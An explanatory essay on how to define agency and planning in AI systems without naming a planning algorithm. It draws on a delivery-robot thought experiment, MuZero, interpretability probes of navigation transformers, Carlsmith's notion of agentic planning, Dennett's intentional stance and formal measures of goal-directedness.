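# Defining agency and planning in AI systems without requiring an explicit planning algorithm

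## What do agency and planning mean, and why is it hard to define them for machines?

Agency, in the broadest sense, is the capacity to act in pursuit of goals. Planning is one way of exercising agency, in which a system decides what to do by working out the consequences of its possible actions. People plan when they compare train times, and chess programs plan when they examine the replies to a move. Most writers would accept this much, but they disagree over what else a system needs before either word applies. Some definitions require a procedure that lists possible actions, predicts their results and compares them. Others don't specify a procedure. For example, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith defines "agentic planning" as making and executing plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world.

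When programmers wrote planners by hand, the choice between these definitions made little practical difference, because they could point to the lines of code that did the planning. Nobody wrote such lines for a modern neural network. Engineers choose a training procedure, which adjusts a very large set of numbers until the network's outputs score well. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Researchers therefore have to investigate whether a trained network plans, and to do that they must first decide what would count as planning.

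### Three delivery robots

Suppose a firm runs three delivery robots in a town with a river. Every morning all three leave the same depot for the same addresses and take the same streets, but they work very differently inside. The list robot looks up each address in a table that stores one route per address. The map robot has a map of the town and runs a program that compares possible routes and picks the shortest. The network robot is a neural network that the firm trained on records of past deliveries. It takes in camera images and an address and outputs steering commands, and no part of it is labeled "map" or "search".

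Then one morning the bridge on the usual route closes. To say what the closure would reveal, some vocabulary helps.

### Policies, models and search

On ordinary mornings, an observer sees the output of each robot's policy, the rule that maps what a system has observed to what it does. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) formally defines a policy π as giving each possible action *a* a probability π(*a* | *h*, *g*), where *h* is the history of all observations and actions so far and *g* is the task. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action. The definition doesn't restrict how a system arrives at the probabilities, so it could look them up in a table or run a search for an hour. The three robots' policies agree on the histories that ordinary mornings produce, but they may differ on histories that have never come up, such as one with a closed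 bridge.

"World model" is a looser term. Zhu calls its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous", since people have applied it to learned simulators, video generators and even policies that contain a model of the world only implicitly. Planning depends on information in the system about what its possible actions would lead to. The map robot has this information because its map shows the result of every turn in town, including turns the robot has never taken. The list robot's table has no information about streets off its stored routes.

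Search is a procedure that generates candidate actions or plans, evaluates them and picks one. The map robot searches each morning after it receives an address, so it does decision-time planning, which means choosing an action by predicting and evaluating consequences at the moment of choice. Planning can also happen earlier. If the firm's engineers ran the map robot's program once for every address and saved the routes, they would have built the list robot. Planning would then have produced the list robot's routes, although the robot itself does no planning when it receives an address.

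Researchers make a related distinction in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. A model-based system chooses actions using a model of their consequences, while a model-free system relies on values or habits learned from past results. For example, a model-free robot might store a score for each turn at each junction and take the turn with the highest score. When the bridge closes, a model-based robot needs only one correction to its map, but the model-free robot has to reach the barrier, do badly, and lower its scores one junction at a time.

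Model-free systems can still appear to plan ahead. A simple program that learns tic-tac-toe by adjusting a table of values can set traps several moves deep for a careless opponent, even though it has no model of the opponent and never searches through sequences of future moves. It can do this because training has adjusted the values to reflect how each position tends to turn out later in the game.

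### MuZero, a planner with separate parts

For a planner whose parts an engineer can point to, the standard example is MuZero, a game-playing program from the company DeepMind. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three learned functions and a search:

- The representation function turns past observations, such as the positions on a Go board, into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers.
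- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a candidate action, and returns a predicted reward and a new hidden state.
- The prediction function takes a hidden state and returns two things: a probability for each next move, and a value, such as the expected winner.
- A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search strings these together. It tries out hypothetical sequences of moves, spends more of its effort on the promising ones, and finally picks a move according to how often the search visited each option.

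MuZero ran 800 such simulations per search in board games and 50 in Atari games. It matched its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, although AlphaZero was given the rules and MuZero had to learn its own substitute for them.

MuZero's model is explicit, at least in the sense that it is a separate component that the search uses, but an explicit model can still be inaccurate. Schrittwieser and colleagues did not require its hidden states to match the real state of the game, only to support good predictions of rewards, values and moves. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) reports that the learned model often gives inaccurate evaluations of ways of playing that differ from those in its training data, and that this limits how much planning can improve on the policy MuZero already has.

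Another MuZero result bears even more directly on the definition. Schrittwieser and colleagues cut the search to a single simulation, so that the program chose Atari moves from its policy network alone, and it still played well. They suggest that by the end of training the network had "learned to internalise the benefits of search". MuZero resembles the map robot when it searches, but with the search off it resembles the network robot, and it is not obvious whether it still plans.

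### What the closed bridge reveals

Take the two easy robots first. The list robot drives to the barrier and stops there. The map robot, once someone or something has deleted the bridge from its map, searches again and goes round by the next crossing. (If nobody updates the map, it drives to the barrier too. Search over a stale map is no better than a stale list.)

This test is not conclusive, because an engineer could give the list robot a second route for when that bridge is closed, and it would then pass. She could even store a route for every combination of closures. With twenty bridges, each open or closed, that takes 2²⁰ entries for each address, a little over a million. So no finite set of closures strictly rules out a list. But a list needs more entries to cover more combinations, so it becomes a less plausible explanation as the robot handles more closures it hasn't met before.

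The network robot's behavior is harder to interpret. If it finds a way around a closure, it may have something like a map, or its training records may have included similar closures. If it fails, it may have no map, or it may have one but not use it properly.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The training text included origins, destinations and turns, but no map. One network, trained only on shortest routes, produced a valid route for 99 per cent of new pairs of origin and destination, and 97 per cent of its routes were the shortest possible. The researchers then introduced detours by replacing some of its turns with other legal turns chosen at random. With detours at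 1 per cent of turns, the share of valid routes fell to 69 per cent, and at 10 per cent of turns it fell to 8 per cent. A detour is arguably a gentler test than a closed bridge, since every street stays open and the taxi only ends up somewhere it would not have gone.

A second network, trained on random walks through the city, did far better. Without detours, 99 per cent of its routes were valid, and 97 per cent were still valid when half the turns were random. But when Vafa and colleagues tried to reconstruct a street map from its output, the map contained physically impossible streets and flyovers that do not exist. They concluded that this network, too, was far from having recovered the map of Manhattan.

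### Three questions to keep apart

Discussions of machine agency often mix three questions: what a system does, what happens inside it, and whether it has the other properties that the word "agent" suggests. The list robot and the map robot show that the first two questions are separate, since on ordinary days they do the same thing by different means. A full account of a robot's behavior and internal workings would still not settle whether it intends anything (as the standard philosophical theory of action requires of an agent), is autonomous, or experiences anything.

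*Comparison of terms related to agency*, an online checklist, collects properties that people may have in mind when they use the word "agency" or related terms. These include searching through possible answers, having an explicit model of the world, acting as if to maximise some quantity, being easier to predict when treated as having intentions, and having been produced by an optimisation process. The suggested test cases include humans, natural selection, a plant, a rocket's targeting system, a thermostat and a bottle cap. A system can have some of these properties without the others. One can predict a thermostat by treating it as wanting the room at twenty degrees, although it doesn't search through anything. A chess program that only does tree search has a model and searches, but few people would call it autonomous.

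A definition can also rule out planning before anyone examines the system. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, point out that earlier work counted an agent as planning at decision time only if it consulted an explicit world model. Model-free agents lack one by definition, so they would not count as planning whatever their networks had learned to do. This seems wrong, because "model-free" describes what engineers built into the agent, not what training may have produced.

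### Looking inside a network

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from a network's internal activity. Belinkov (2021) reviews the method in *Probing Classifiers*. To probe the network robot for its location, researchers would record the activity of one layer, a list of numbers, at many moments on many trips, and label each record with the street where the robot was. They would train the classifier on some of the trips and test it on the rest. A linear probe, the usual kind, scores each street by taking a weighted sum of the numbers, and picks the street with the highest score. Bush and colleagues also train the same kind of probe on the network's raw input, to check whether the probe is computing the answer itself. If the probe passes these tests, the layer contains information about location, but the rest of the network may not use it. *Probing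 the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports probes that scored well above chance even on a property that the experimenters had added to the data as random noise. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent either, because, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes, a linear probe can miss information that a more complicated one would recover.

In a causal intervention, researchers go further by changing the internal activity and checking whether behaviour changes as predicted. If the robot steers using the location encoded in one of its layers, overwriting "north bank" with "south bank" there should make it steer as though it were on the south bank. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used both tools on a network that counts objects in pictures. They copied activity from a run on one picture into a run on another and checked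 whether the answer changed. In the final layers, a probe could read the count from the activity at an object's position with over 90 per cent accuracy, yet swapping that activity did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly, but copying one object's activity from a two-object picture into a one-object picture changed the answer from one to two. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) finds a similar mismatch in a small transformer, where ordinary linear probes read a quantity accurately but fail as guides to changing it.

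Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, applied both tools to the Manhattan networks. In the one trained on random routes, they could read the taxi's position from the network's activity with at least 90 per cent accuracy for 99.6 per cent of intersections. They then tested an edit they call teleportation. With the taxi one move from its destination, they subtracted the internal pattern for its true intersection and added the pattern for another intersection, also one move away but in a different direction. In 93 per cent of 200 test scenes, the network chose the move that was right for the false location. It never did so without the edit, and did so 8 per cent of the time with patterns for random intersections. This is good evidence that the network has a map and uses it. Its illegal turns came mostly from losing track of its position, typically far into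 a long trip with the destination still distant, when the signal for the current position weakened and patterns for other intersections interfered. Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of trips without an illegal turn from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. On this account, the network had a good map, and the impossible streets in the reconstructed map appeared because it sometimes mistook its position.

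In the network trained on shortest routes, only 12.7 per cent of intersections passed the same reading test, and the streets between them were mostly unreadable. But the network did have an internal signal for the direction of the destination, and Beckmann and colleagues could change that signal to make the taxi head elsewhere. On undisturbed trips, both networks had produced valid routes 99 per cent of the time. The closed bridge would probably have distinguished the two, but it would not have shown that one had a map and the other had little more than a sense of direction. Whether a sense of direction is enough of a world model to plan with depends on how planning is defined.

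## Can planning be defined without naming an algorithm?

Carlsmith defines planning without naming an algorithm in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report on whether people might lose control of advanced AI systems that seek power. He wanted a name for the kind of thinking that would let a system notice that power is useful for its objectives. He says a system does "agentic planning" if it relies on models of the world to make and carry out plans that serve its objectives. This isn't very different from "agency", he says, but he prefers to stress planning because people readily say a microwave is "trying" to warm their food, but are less tempted to say it is planning to.

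On its own, the definition only explains "planning" in terms of "plan", "objective" and "model", which are no clearer. The clarifications that follow it matter more.

### From planning a trip to a general standard

Carlsmith starts from examples of human thinking, such as planning a trip from New York to San Francisco and then taking it, working out the safest way to cut down a tree, or designing part of a particle collider. He thinks people usually understand this kind of thinking as a pattern with two parts:

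- (a) using a model of the world that represents how possible actions cause outcomes, in order to
- (b) select actions whose outcomes rate highly by some criteria, which may be quite complicated.

The traveler, for instance, knows that a flight takes about six hours and a train several days, and she picks the flight because she wants to arrive by evening. The pattern also helps other people explain her behavior. If she turns up at the wrong airport, they will suspect her model of the world was wrong. If she takes the train even though she knows it is slower, they will suspect she cares about something besides speed.

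Some programs follow the pattern explicitly, including MuZero's tree search and programs that use backward chaining, which Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* describes. (Carlsmith cites this undated page when explaining the pattern, and believes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, wrote it.) A backward-chaining program starts from the desired outcome and finds an event that would bring it about, then an event that would bring about that event, and so on until it reaches an action it can take now. For example, it would work back from being in San Francisco to boarding a flight, and then to buying a ticket.

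Carlsmith notes that some dispute whether humans "actually" do anything like (a) and (b), let alone run a formal algorithm. He doesn't try to settle the dispute, and for his purposes humans only have to do something close enough to (a) and (b) that it makes sense, at least sometimes, to predict their behavior with the pattern in mind. He applies the same standard to machines. An agentic planner may use any algorithm and form of representation, as long as these are close enough to (a) and (b), "at some level of abstraction", to "justify similar predictions".

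The words about abstraction matter because a planner, examined in enough detail, no longer looks like one. Pulling a hand away from a hot stove seems like a reflex, a simple if-then rule in the nervous system, and quite different from planning a trip. But Carlsmith points out that all complex cognition consists of many simpler steps or if-thens, so finding only if-thens inside a system would not show that it doesn't plan. MuZero's search, too, is just arithmetic at a low enough level. Carlsmith treats resemblance to trip-planning as a matter of degree, which depends partly on how sophisticated and flexible the models and plans are.

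### What an agentic planner can do without

Carlsmith lists ten things that he is not assuming about agentic planners, and several of them concern goals. The system needs no explicitly represented objective function, which Hubinger and colleagues had made part of their definition of an optimizer in 2019. Nor does it have to be helpful to think of the system as maximising expected utility. A system that did so would score each action *a* by

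EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) · U(*o*), summed over the possible outcomes *o*,

where P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of an outcome given the action and U(*o*) is the value the system puts on that outcome. It would then take the action with the highest score. Part (b) of Carlsmith's pattern only requires outcomes that rate highly, so a traveler who books the first acceptable flight is still planning. Her objectives also don't need to be simple, long-term or constant, or to follow from some tidy set of basic values.

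The word "objectives" can still suggest something grander than this. The grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy solicited reviews of Carlsmith's draft, and he posted them with some of his replies in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). One reviewer, Ben Garfinkel, worries in his answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* that talk of objectives leads readers to imagine single-minded systems trying to change the world. His counterexample is a couch potato who considers going to the gym, then decides to stay in. Carlsmith agrees that the couch potato is an agentic planner, whose objectives include eating snacks, watching good movies and avoiding hassle.

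Agentic planners also don't have to plan all the time. A system may plan only after someone gives it a task and have no goals between tasks, or it may plan in order to take a single action. It doesn't have to modify itself or keep learning while in use. It needs no particular means of acting on the world, so a system that can only answer questions may count. An agentic planner's plans can also be about its own workings, such as how to divide its computation within a task.

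Another item on the list is that an agentic planner can consist of parts that are not agentic planners. In Carlsmith's example, a company automates its chief executive's long-term planning. One system predicts how a plan would affect earnings, a second generates plans that should score well on that prediction, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth splits the plan into tasks for other systems. None of the four needs to have the objective of raising earnings by acceptable means, but together they plan with that objective. MuZero is arguably similar, since its dynamics function only predicts.

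Finally, Carlsmith does not assume that anyone can easily tell whether a system is planning, so a system's record so far may not show whether it is.

### Which systems count

MuZero counts under Carlsmith's definition because it learns a model of a game to plan its moves. Carlsmith also includes the game-playing programs AlphaZero and AlphaGo and, more tentatively, various self-driving cars. A system can therefore meet the definition with a narrow model and a short-lived objective. AlphaGo's model covers only the Go board, and its objective ends with the game.

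Carlsmith excludes thermostats, bottle caps, forest fires, balls rolling downhill and robots that twitch at random, because none of them does anything close enough to using a model of the world to plan for the outcomes it causes. The fire example comes from Katja Grace, who often uses fires to show that a system can satisfy many proposed definitions of agency without being an agent. A fire tends to bring about a certain kind of outcome, burnt forest, fairly robustly from many starting points, so a definition that required only this would include fires.

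AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, carried out complex and flexible strategies over long stretches of play. In 2021 Carlsmith still considered it an open question how far it did anything close enough to representing the long-term consequences of its actions and acting on them. He thought GPT-3, a language model trained to predict human-written text, might have planned in some way while generating text, but that its outputs need not reveal this directly. He found many animal behaviors similarly unclear.

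He also warns against inferring that a system plans because its task is difficult. It was unclear whether the systems that wrote complex code or played StarCraft planned at all, though one might have expected these tasks to require high-level planning. His impression is that people have often been wrong when they argued that a machine would need some ability for a task because humans use it.

A system that only writes plans is not planning in Carlsmith's sense either. Given the opening of an excellent business plan, a GPT-3-like system might write the rest, including budgets and deadlines. But this counts as planning only if the system generates the plan in order to choose outputs that promote its own objectives. The plan-generating part of the automated chief executive fails to qualify for the same reason, although the whole system qualifies.

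Of the three delivery robots, the map robot clearly qualifies, since its map supplies part (a) of the pattern and its search supplies part (b). The list robot does not, at least judging by how it works, because its table contains nothing about what would happen if it turned left instead of right. The network robot's case is unclear, as AlphaStar's and GPT-3's were in 2021, because records of its trips might fit a planner, a memorised list or something in between.

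### Behavior or process?

The list robot is a harder case if it has the million-entry list that covers every combination of bridge closures. On any morning when only bridges have changed, someone who assumes the robot has a map and wants the shortest open route will predict its path perfectly, even though the robot only looks up the route in its list. Whether it is an agentic planner depends on how one reads Carlsmith's standard.

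On a behavior reading, a system is an agentic planner if treating it as one lets us predict what it does. Part of Carlsmith's text supports this reading, since the standard is about justifying predictions. He says he will speak as though agentic planners really use models to choose plans, as opposed to "behaving just like" systems that do, and adds that any difference is by hypothesis not a "predictively relevant one".

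On a process reading, a system must also choose its actions by something like modeling their consequences. This reading has support too, since Carlsmith excludes fires because they don't use a model. His standard also says that a system's internal algorithms and forms of representation must be close enough to (a) and (b). So the comparison is between processes, and prediction is used to decide how similar they must be.

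*Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, an analysis for the organisation Convergence, reads Carlsmith's 2021 definition as being about internal structure and his 2023 report as being about prediction, which is closer to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view of agency. It adds that Carlsmith probably doesn't mean to choose between the two readings, since his aim is to predict what AI systems will do. That seems right, but the predictive standard already appears in the 2021 work, so the readings don't divide neatly by date.

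Carlsmith leans more clearly toward process in his exchange with Garfinkel. Garfinkel thinks of planning as a process that uses a simulation to improve a system's policy, so a planner must be able to get better at some tasks without new experience. A person with errands to run, for example, will probably find a better route if given time to think. Garfinkel therefore doubts that a feedforward network with frozen weights can plan, because information passes once through its fixed series of layers and the network changes only if further training changes its weights.

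Carlsmith replies that such a network could plan. It might run simulations of what different actions would lead to and pick an action on that basis, even if its overall mapping from inputs to outputs stayed the same. He cares whether a system pursues its objectives by working out how its possible actions would affect the world and choosing accordingly, and he says "simulations" is somewhat more specific than what he has in mind. The map robot makes his position look reasonable. If its policy is the rule that maps an address and a map to a route, searching doesn't change the policy, because the search is how the robot carries the policy out, yet it would be odd to conclude that the robot doesn't plan.

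This reply is hard to fit with a purely behavioral reading, since it is about what happens between input and output. But most of the classifications come out the same on either reading, so they give little reason to prefer one. For example, someone who predicted a forest fire by treating it as a planner would often be wrong. A planner that aimed to burn the whole forest would spare a narrow strip of trees if it needed them later to get past a clearing, whereas a fire burns whatever is next to it and dry enough. Similarly, when Carlsmith says that GPT-3's observed outputs may not reveal planning, he could mean that the evidence is inside the network or in outputs nobody has seen yet.

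| System | Does treating it as a planner predict its behavior? | Does it choose by modeling consequences? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Map robot | Yes, given what is on its map | Yes |
| List robot with one route per address | Only while those routes are open | No |
| List robot with a route for every combination of bridge closures | Yes, if nothing but the bridges changes | No |
| Forest fire | Poorly | No |
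| MuZero with its search cut to one simulation | Largely, on Atari games | Unclear |

### The range of situations

The entries for the list robots depend on which situations one includes, and Carlsmith doesn't specify a range. If only situations a system has already encountered count, the range is too narrow, since even the simplest list robot passes on ordinary mornings. Arbital calls such systems "pseudoconsequentialist" because they behave in some ways as if they chose actions for their results, but without an explicit model or forecasts. Examples include a program that learned the video game Pong by trial and error and repeats whatever won before, and natural selection, which shaped animals as though it were aiming at reproduction. Describing either as having aims predicts its behavior fairly well while the environment stays the same. Those predictions can fail when the environment changes,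 as when humans began to use birth control and natural selection did not immediately respond.

Including every possible situation would be too demanding. People don't always plan, and Carlsmith says agentic planners needn't either. MuZero's model is often inaccurate about ways of playing unlike those it trained on. The map robot drives up to a closed bridge if its map is out of date, but that isn't evidence that the robot doesn't plan.

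A better range would include situations where the consequences of actions have changed and the system has information about the change. Suppose someone deletes a bridge from the map robot's map. The robot should change every route that used the bridge, including routes to addresses where it has never met an obstacle, and keep the others. We can work out all of these changes beforehand from the one deletion. The list robot can match them only if its engineer foresaw that particular deletion.

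Garfinkel objects that learning from experience can in principle produce any policy that planning can, so AlphaGo without any planning could match the standard version if it had enough experience. Carlsmith answers with cases where experience is scarce, such as a system that arrives on a new planet and has to build a working car from unfamiliar materials by a deadline. He finds it very hard to see how the system could succeed without a detailed model of its surroundings and predictions of what its actions would do. The two can both be right, because Garfinkel's point concerns what is possible with unlimited experience. This suggests that the range should consist of new situations that leave little room for trial and error, which is also where Carlsmith thinks planning is especially useful.

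With a wide enough range, the behavior reading comes close to the process reading. If the town has 300 stretches of street and any of them may be closed, a complete list needs 2³⁰⁰ entries per address, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. That is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no physical robot could store the list. A robot that handled whatever closures came up would have to work out its routes from something far more compact. It would not need a street map or a search, but whatever it used would have to contain information about where the streets lead. Carlsmith could therefore keep a standard based on prediction, exclude lists in practice, and still not name an algorithm. However, applying the standard requires knowing what is new to a system, which is difficult to establish for a network trained on a large part of the internet.

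### How close is close enough?

Even with the range fixed, the predictions will sometimes fail, and Carlsmith doesn't say how often they may. The network that Vafa and colleagues trained on shortest taxi routes in Manhattan illustrates the difficulty. A planner with an accurate map should always find a valid route. This network rarely did when random detours were added at 10 per cent of its turns, so it clearly can't be treated as a planner with a good map. The case is less clear with detours at 1 per cent of turns, because the network still succeeded more than two thirds of the time and people with good maps also get lost.

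It also matters what one is trying to predict. Beckmann and colleagues found that this network had a sense of direction but not much of a map. An observer would usually have been right to expect it to head roughly the right way, but wrong to expect it to find its way back after several wrong turns. In reply to Garfinkel, Carlsmith similarly says that Google seems like an agent in some sense, but that anyone who predicted its behavior as though it were a very large human would probably go wrong in many cases.

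Carlsmith could accept all this as part of the definition. He already says that similarity to human planning comes in degrees, so he could call a system an agentic planner for certain predictions over a certain range of situations. This would suit the delivery firm, which mainly wants to know whether its robots will cope with the next closure. But the robot with the million-entry list would then count as a planner where bridges are concerned, and that seems wrong for someone who wants to know what the robot will do when a new road opens.

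He could also say that a system's internal process determines whether it is planning, and that successful prediction is evidence of planning. A planner must have some information about what its actions would lead to, and its choices must depend on that information, whatever form it takes and however the system uses it. This version fits his exchange with Garfinkel and all his verdicts from 2021. It excludes every list robot, however long the list, and explains why AlphaStar could play so flexibly and still be an unclear case. His remark that the difference between planning and "behaving just like" planning doesn't matter would then apply only to systems whose inner workings are close enough to (a) and (b). This is probably the better reading, although it makes the definition harder to apply, since an observer may have to look inside a system to be sure whether it is planning.

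Both replies leave Carlsmith with a problem about objectives. Garfinkel points out that a planning process could in principle produce any policy. So if an observer may credit a system with any objective, even a ball rolling downhill behaves exactly like a planner whose objective is to roll as balls do. Treating the ball as a planner always predicts its motion correctly, but adds nothing to what physics already predicts. To exclude such cases by behavior alone, Carlsmith would need to limit the objectives an observer may attribute to a system, and he doesn't.

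## When is it justified to say that a system pursues a goal?

An observer who judges by behavior alone needs a rule for when to attribute a goal, because without one even the rolling ball would count as having a goal. In the best-known proposal, Daniel Dennett holds that attributing goals to a system is justified when it helps predict what the system will do. Since 2018, researchers have turned this idea into formulas, which makes it easier to see where it works and where it doesn't.

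### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, imagines someone playing against a chess computer and trying to predict its next move. He describes three strategies for doing this, which he calls stances:

- From the physical stance, the player works from the machine's actual physical state and the laws of nature. She could in principle trace the effects of each input through the circuits until the machine prints a move, but in practice this would be hopeless. The physical stance is mostly useful for breakdowns, as when she predicts that a computer won't answer because nobody has plugged it in.
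- From the design stance, she follows the instructions in the program and assumes that every part does its job.
- From the intentional stance, she works out the best move, given the computer's goals (such as checkmate and winning pieces), the rules, and the information it has. She then predicts that the computer will make that move.

Dennett thought that the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, and that an opponent's best hope of predicting a program's moves was to treat it rather like an intelligent human. He called such predictions precarious because they fail if the program has a weakness or if the opponent can't work out the best move herself.

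His definition does not imply that the computer really has beliefs and desires. Someone who prefers to talk about its "information-store and goal-specifications" will make the same predictions. The decision to adopt the intentional stance is "pragmatic", and the same person can use it when playing against the computer, the design stance when improving the program and the physical stance when repairing the machine. We take the intentional stance toward animals too. If a mouse can see a cat waiting at one mousehole and cheese at another, we expect it to go for the cheese, even if we know nothing about its training.

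This prediction combines desires with beliefs, and Dennett points out that we can only attribute the two together. If the mouse runs toward the cat, it may not be afraid of cats, or it may not have seen this one. To attribute desires and beliefs to living things, he relies on their evident needs and on the assumption that natural selection has designed them well. For a chess program, the rules of chess supply the goal. It is less clear what to rely on for a neural network, whose training may have produced goals that nobody chose.

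The stance also assumes that a system acts rationally, which people often don't. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, calls this a devastating problem. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives the wrong change, we suppose that he is not yet good at sums, rather than that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat us. But an ideally rational system can't be bad at sums, so Dennett's notion can't account for such an ordinary mistake. Dennett does say that we start by assuming a system is highly rational and lower that estimate as flaws appear, but he gives no rule for how far we can lower it before we should drop the stance. The mathematical versions handle such mistakes better because they allow a system to pursue a goal imperfectly.

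### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, leave out the design stance and compare two kinds of hypothesis about a system. A device hypothesis directly states what the system will output for each input. An agent hypothesis names a goal and derives the outputs by working out what would achieve it. The observer starts with even odds between the two kinds, records the system's behavior, and applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence:

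P(agent | behavior) = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

Here *A* is the probability of the recorded outputs under the agent hypotheses, averaged over many possible goals, and *D* is the corresponding average for the device hypotheses. The general version gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions.

This gives a plausible answer for a falling stone. We could say that the stone wants to reach the ground, but we would still have to explain why it follows a parabola, and Newtonian physics predicts the parabola directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network, which picks Go moves without any tree search, falls clearly on the agent side. A mechanical description of it would consist mostly of a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win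 at Go" is short. (By the same reasoning, the delivery robot with a million stored routes would count as an agent.)

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moves around a small grid containing walls and four colored balloons. In their device hypotheses, the triangle's next step depends only on its last move and on what is in the cell ahead, which already allows about 10¹⁴ deterministic rules. In their agent hypotheses, the triangle heads for one of the balloons and usually takes a best step toward it. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each set of hypotheses assigned to a path, so a lower number means a better prediction.

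| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | Better described as |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have been enough | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Toward one balloon, then another, if agents may not change goals | 64.5 | 92.1 | Device |
| The same path, if agents may occasionally change goals | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
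| 100 random steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

The gap for the straight path to the magenta balloon corresponds to odds of more than 900 to 1 in favor of an agent. The slow trip to the blue balloon also counts as an agent's, even though it took nearly twice as many steps as necessary, because a simple reactive rule would have been unlikely to get there. This only partly answers Stich's objection, because the method treats mistakes as random, and a boy who always forgets to carry the one makes the same mistake every time.

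The two rows for the path with a change of direction show that the verdict depends on which hypotheses the observer allows. The triangle's movements are the same in both, but the verdict changes once agents may switch goals. In another test, the triangle turned whenever it met a wall, and the method classified it as a device. The four goals on the list did not include avoiding walls, so the method could not attribute that goal to the triangle.

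The conclusion also depends on how the observer weights the hypotheses. If the device hypotheses include every possible computer program, some of those programs are planners, so describing an agent as a device never takes more than a fixed amount of extra description. If the observer instead gives less weight to slow programs, device hypotheses are penalized for computing time, while agent hypotheses aren't penalized for the time planning takes. Orseau and colleagues warn that everything may then look like an agent, and they suggest adding a penalty for agent hypotheses to compensate.

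### A score for goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also starts from Dennett but produces a score for a particular goal. In its running example, a mouse is in the middle of a corridor, with cheese equally likely to be to its left or right. The mouse sees where the cheese is, then moves left or right. It is goal-directed toward the cheese to the extent that we can predict its choices by assuming it is trying to get the cheese.

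To turn this into a number, they need to know what a cheese-seeking mouse would do, and they don't want to assume that it would always succeed. So for every level of success a mouse could have, they take the policy that reaches that level and is otherwise as random as possible. In a single choice, these policies have the form

π′(*d* | *s*) = exp(β · *U*(*d*, *s*)) / Σ exp(β · *U*(*d*′, *s*)), with the sum over all the options *d*′,

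where *s* is what the mouse observes, *d* is what it does, *U*(*d*, *s*) is the expected value of that action for the supposed goal, and β says how reliably the mouse pursues the goal. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always picks the best option. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is then

MEG(π) = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( ln π′(*d* | *s*) − ln(1/*n*) ) ].

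The sum runs over the system's decisions, *n* is the number of options at each, and E is the average over the system's behavior under its actual policy π. The observer finds the version of the goal hypothesis that best predicts the system and measures how much better that version predicts than random guessing.

Suppose the mouse goes toward the cheese 9 times in 10, and that cheese is worth +1 and no cheese −1. The best-predicting policy also goes toward the cheese with probability 0.9, which requires β = ln 3, or about 1.1. Its average log-probability for the mouse's choices is

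0.9 · ln 0.9 + 0.1 · ln 0.1 ≈ −0.325,

while guessing gives ln 0.5 ≈ −0.693. The difference is about 0.37 nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. A mouse that chooses at random scores 0, and one that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

These numbers measure the evidence that the mouse's choices are not accidental. If the mouse makes ten choices and gets nine right, the 90 per cent hypothesis gives that sequence about 40 times the probability that guessing does, and the logarithm of 40 is about ten times 0.37. The score therefore tends to be higher in larger problems, where the system makes more decisions. A mouse that avoids the cheese 9 times in 10 also scores 0.37, because its choices are just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

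If the observer doesn't know the goal, she can try a whole class of goals and keep the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues scored an agent with and without specifying its goal, in a small grid world with a cliff along the top, where the wind sometimes blew the agent toward the edge. As they made the agent's policy more random, both scores fell toward zero. Then they made the task easier by enlarging the goal area from one square to as many as four in each direction. The score for the true goal fell, since reaching a large target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. But the score with an unknown goal stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so its behavior also fit the narrower goal of reaching only those.

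### Unwilling or unable?

A mouse that finds the cheese 6 times in 10 gets a MEG score of only 0.02. It may not care much about cheese, or it may want cheese badly and have a poor sense of smell. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these possibilities. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use the resources and capabilities it has for a given goal, and they measure it as

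GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its capabilities − random performance).

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. If random pairs average 15 cm, the model's measuring skill would allow 18 cm, and it builds 17 cm, it scores two thirds. A less skilled model can score 1 by building as tall as its skill allows, even if its towers are short.

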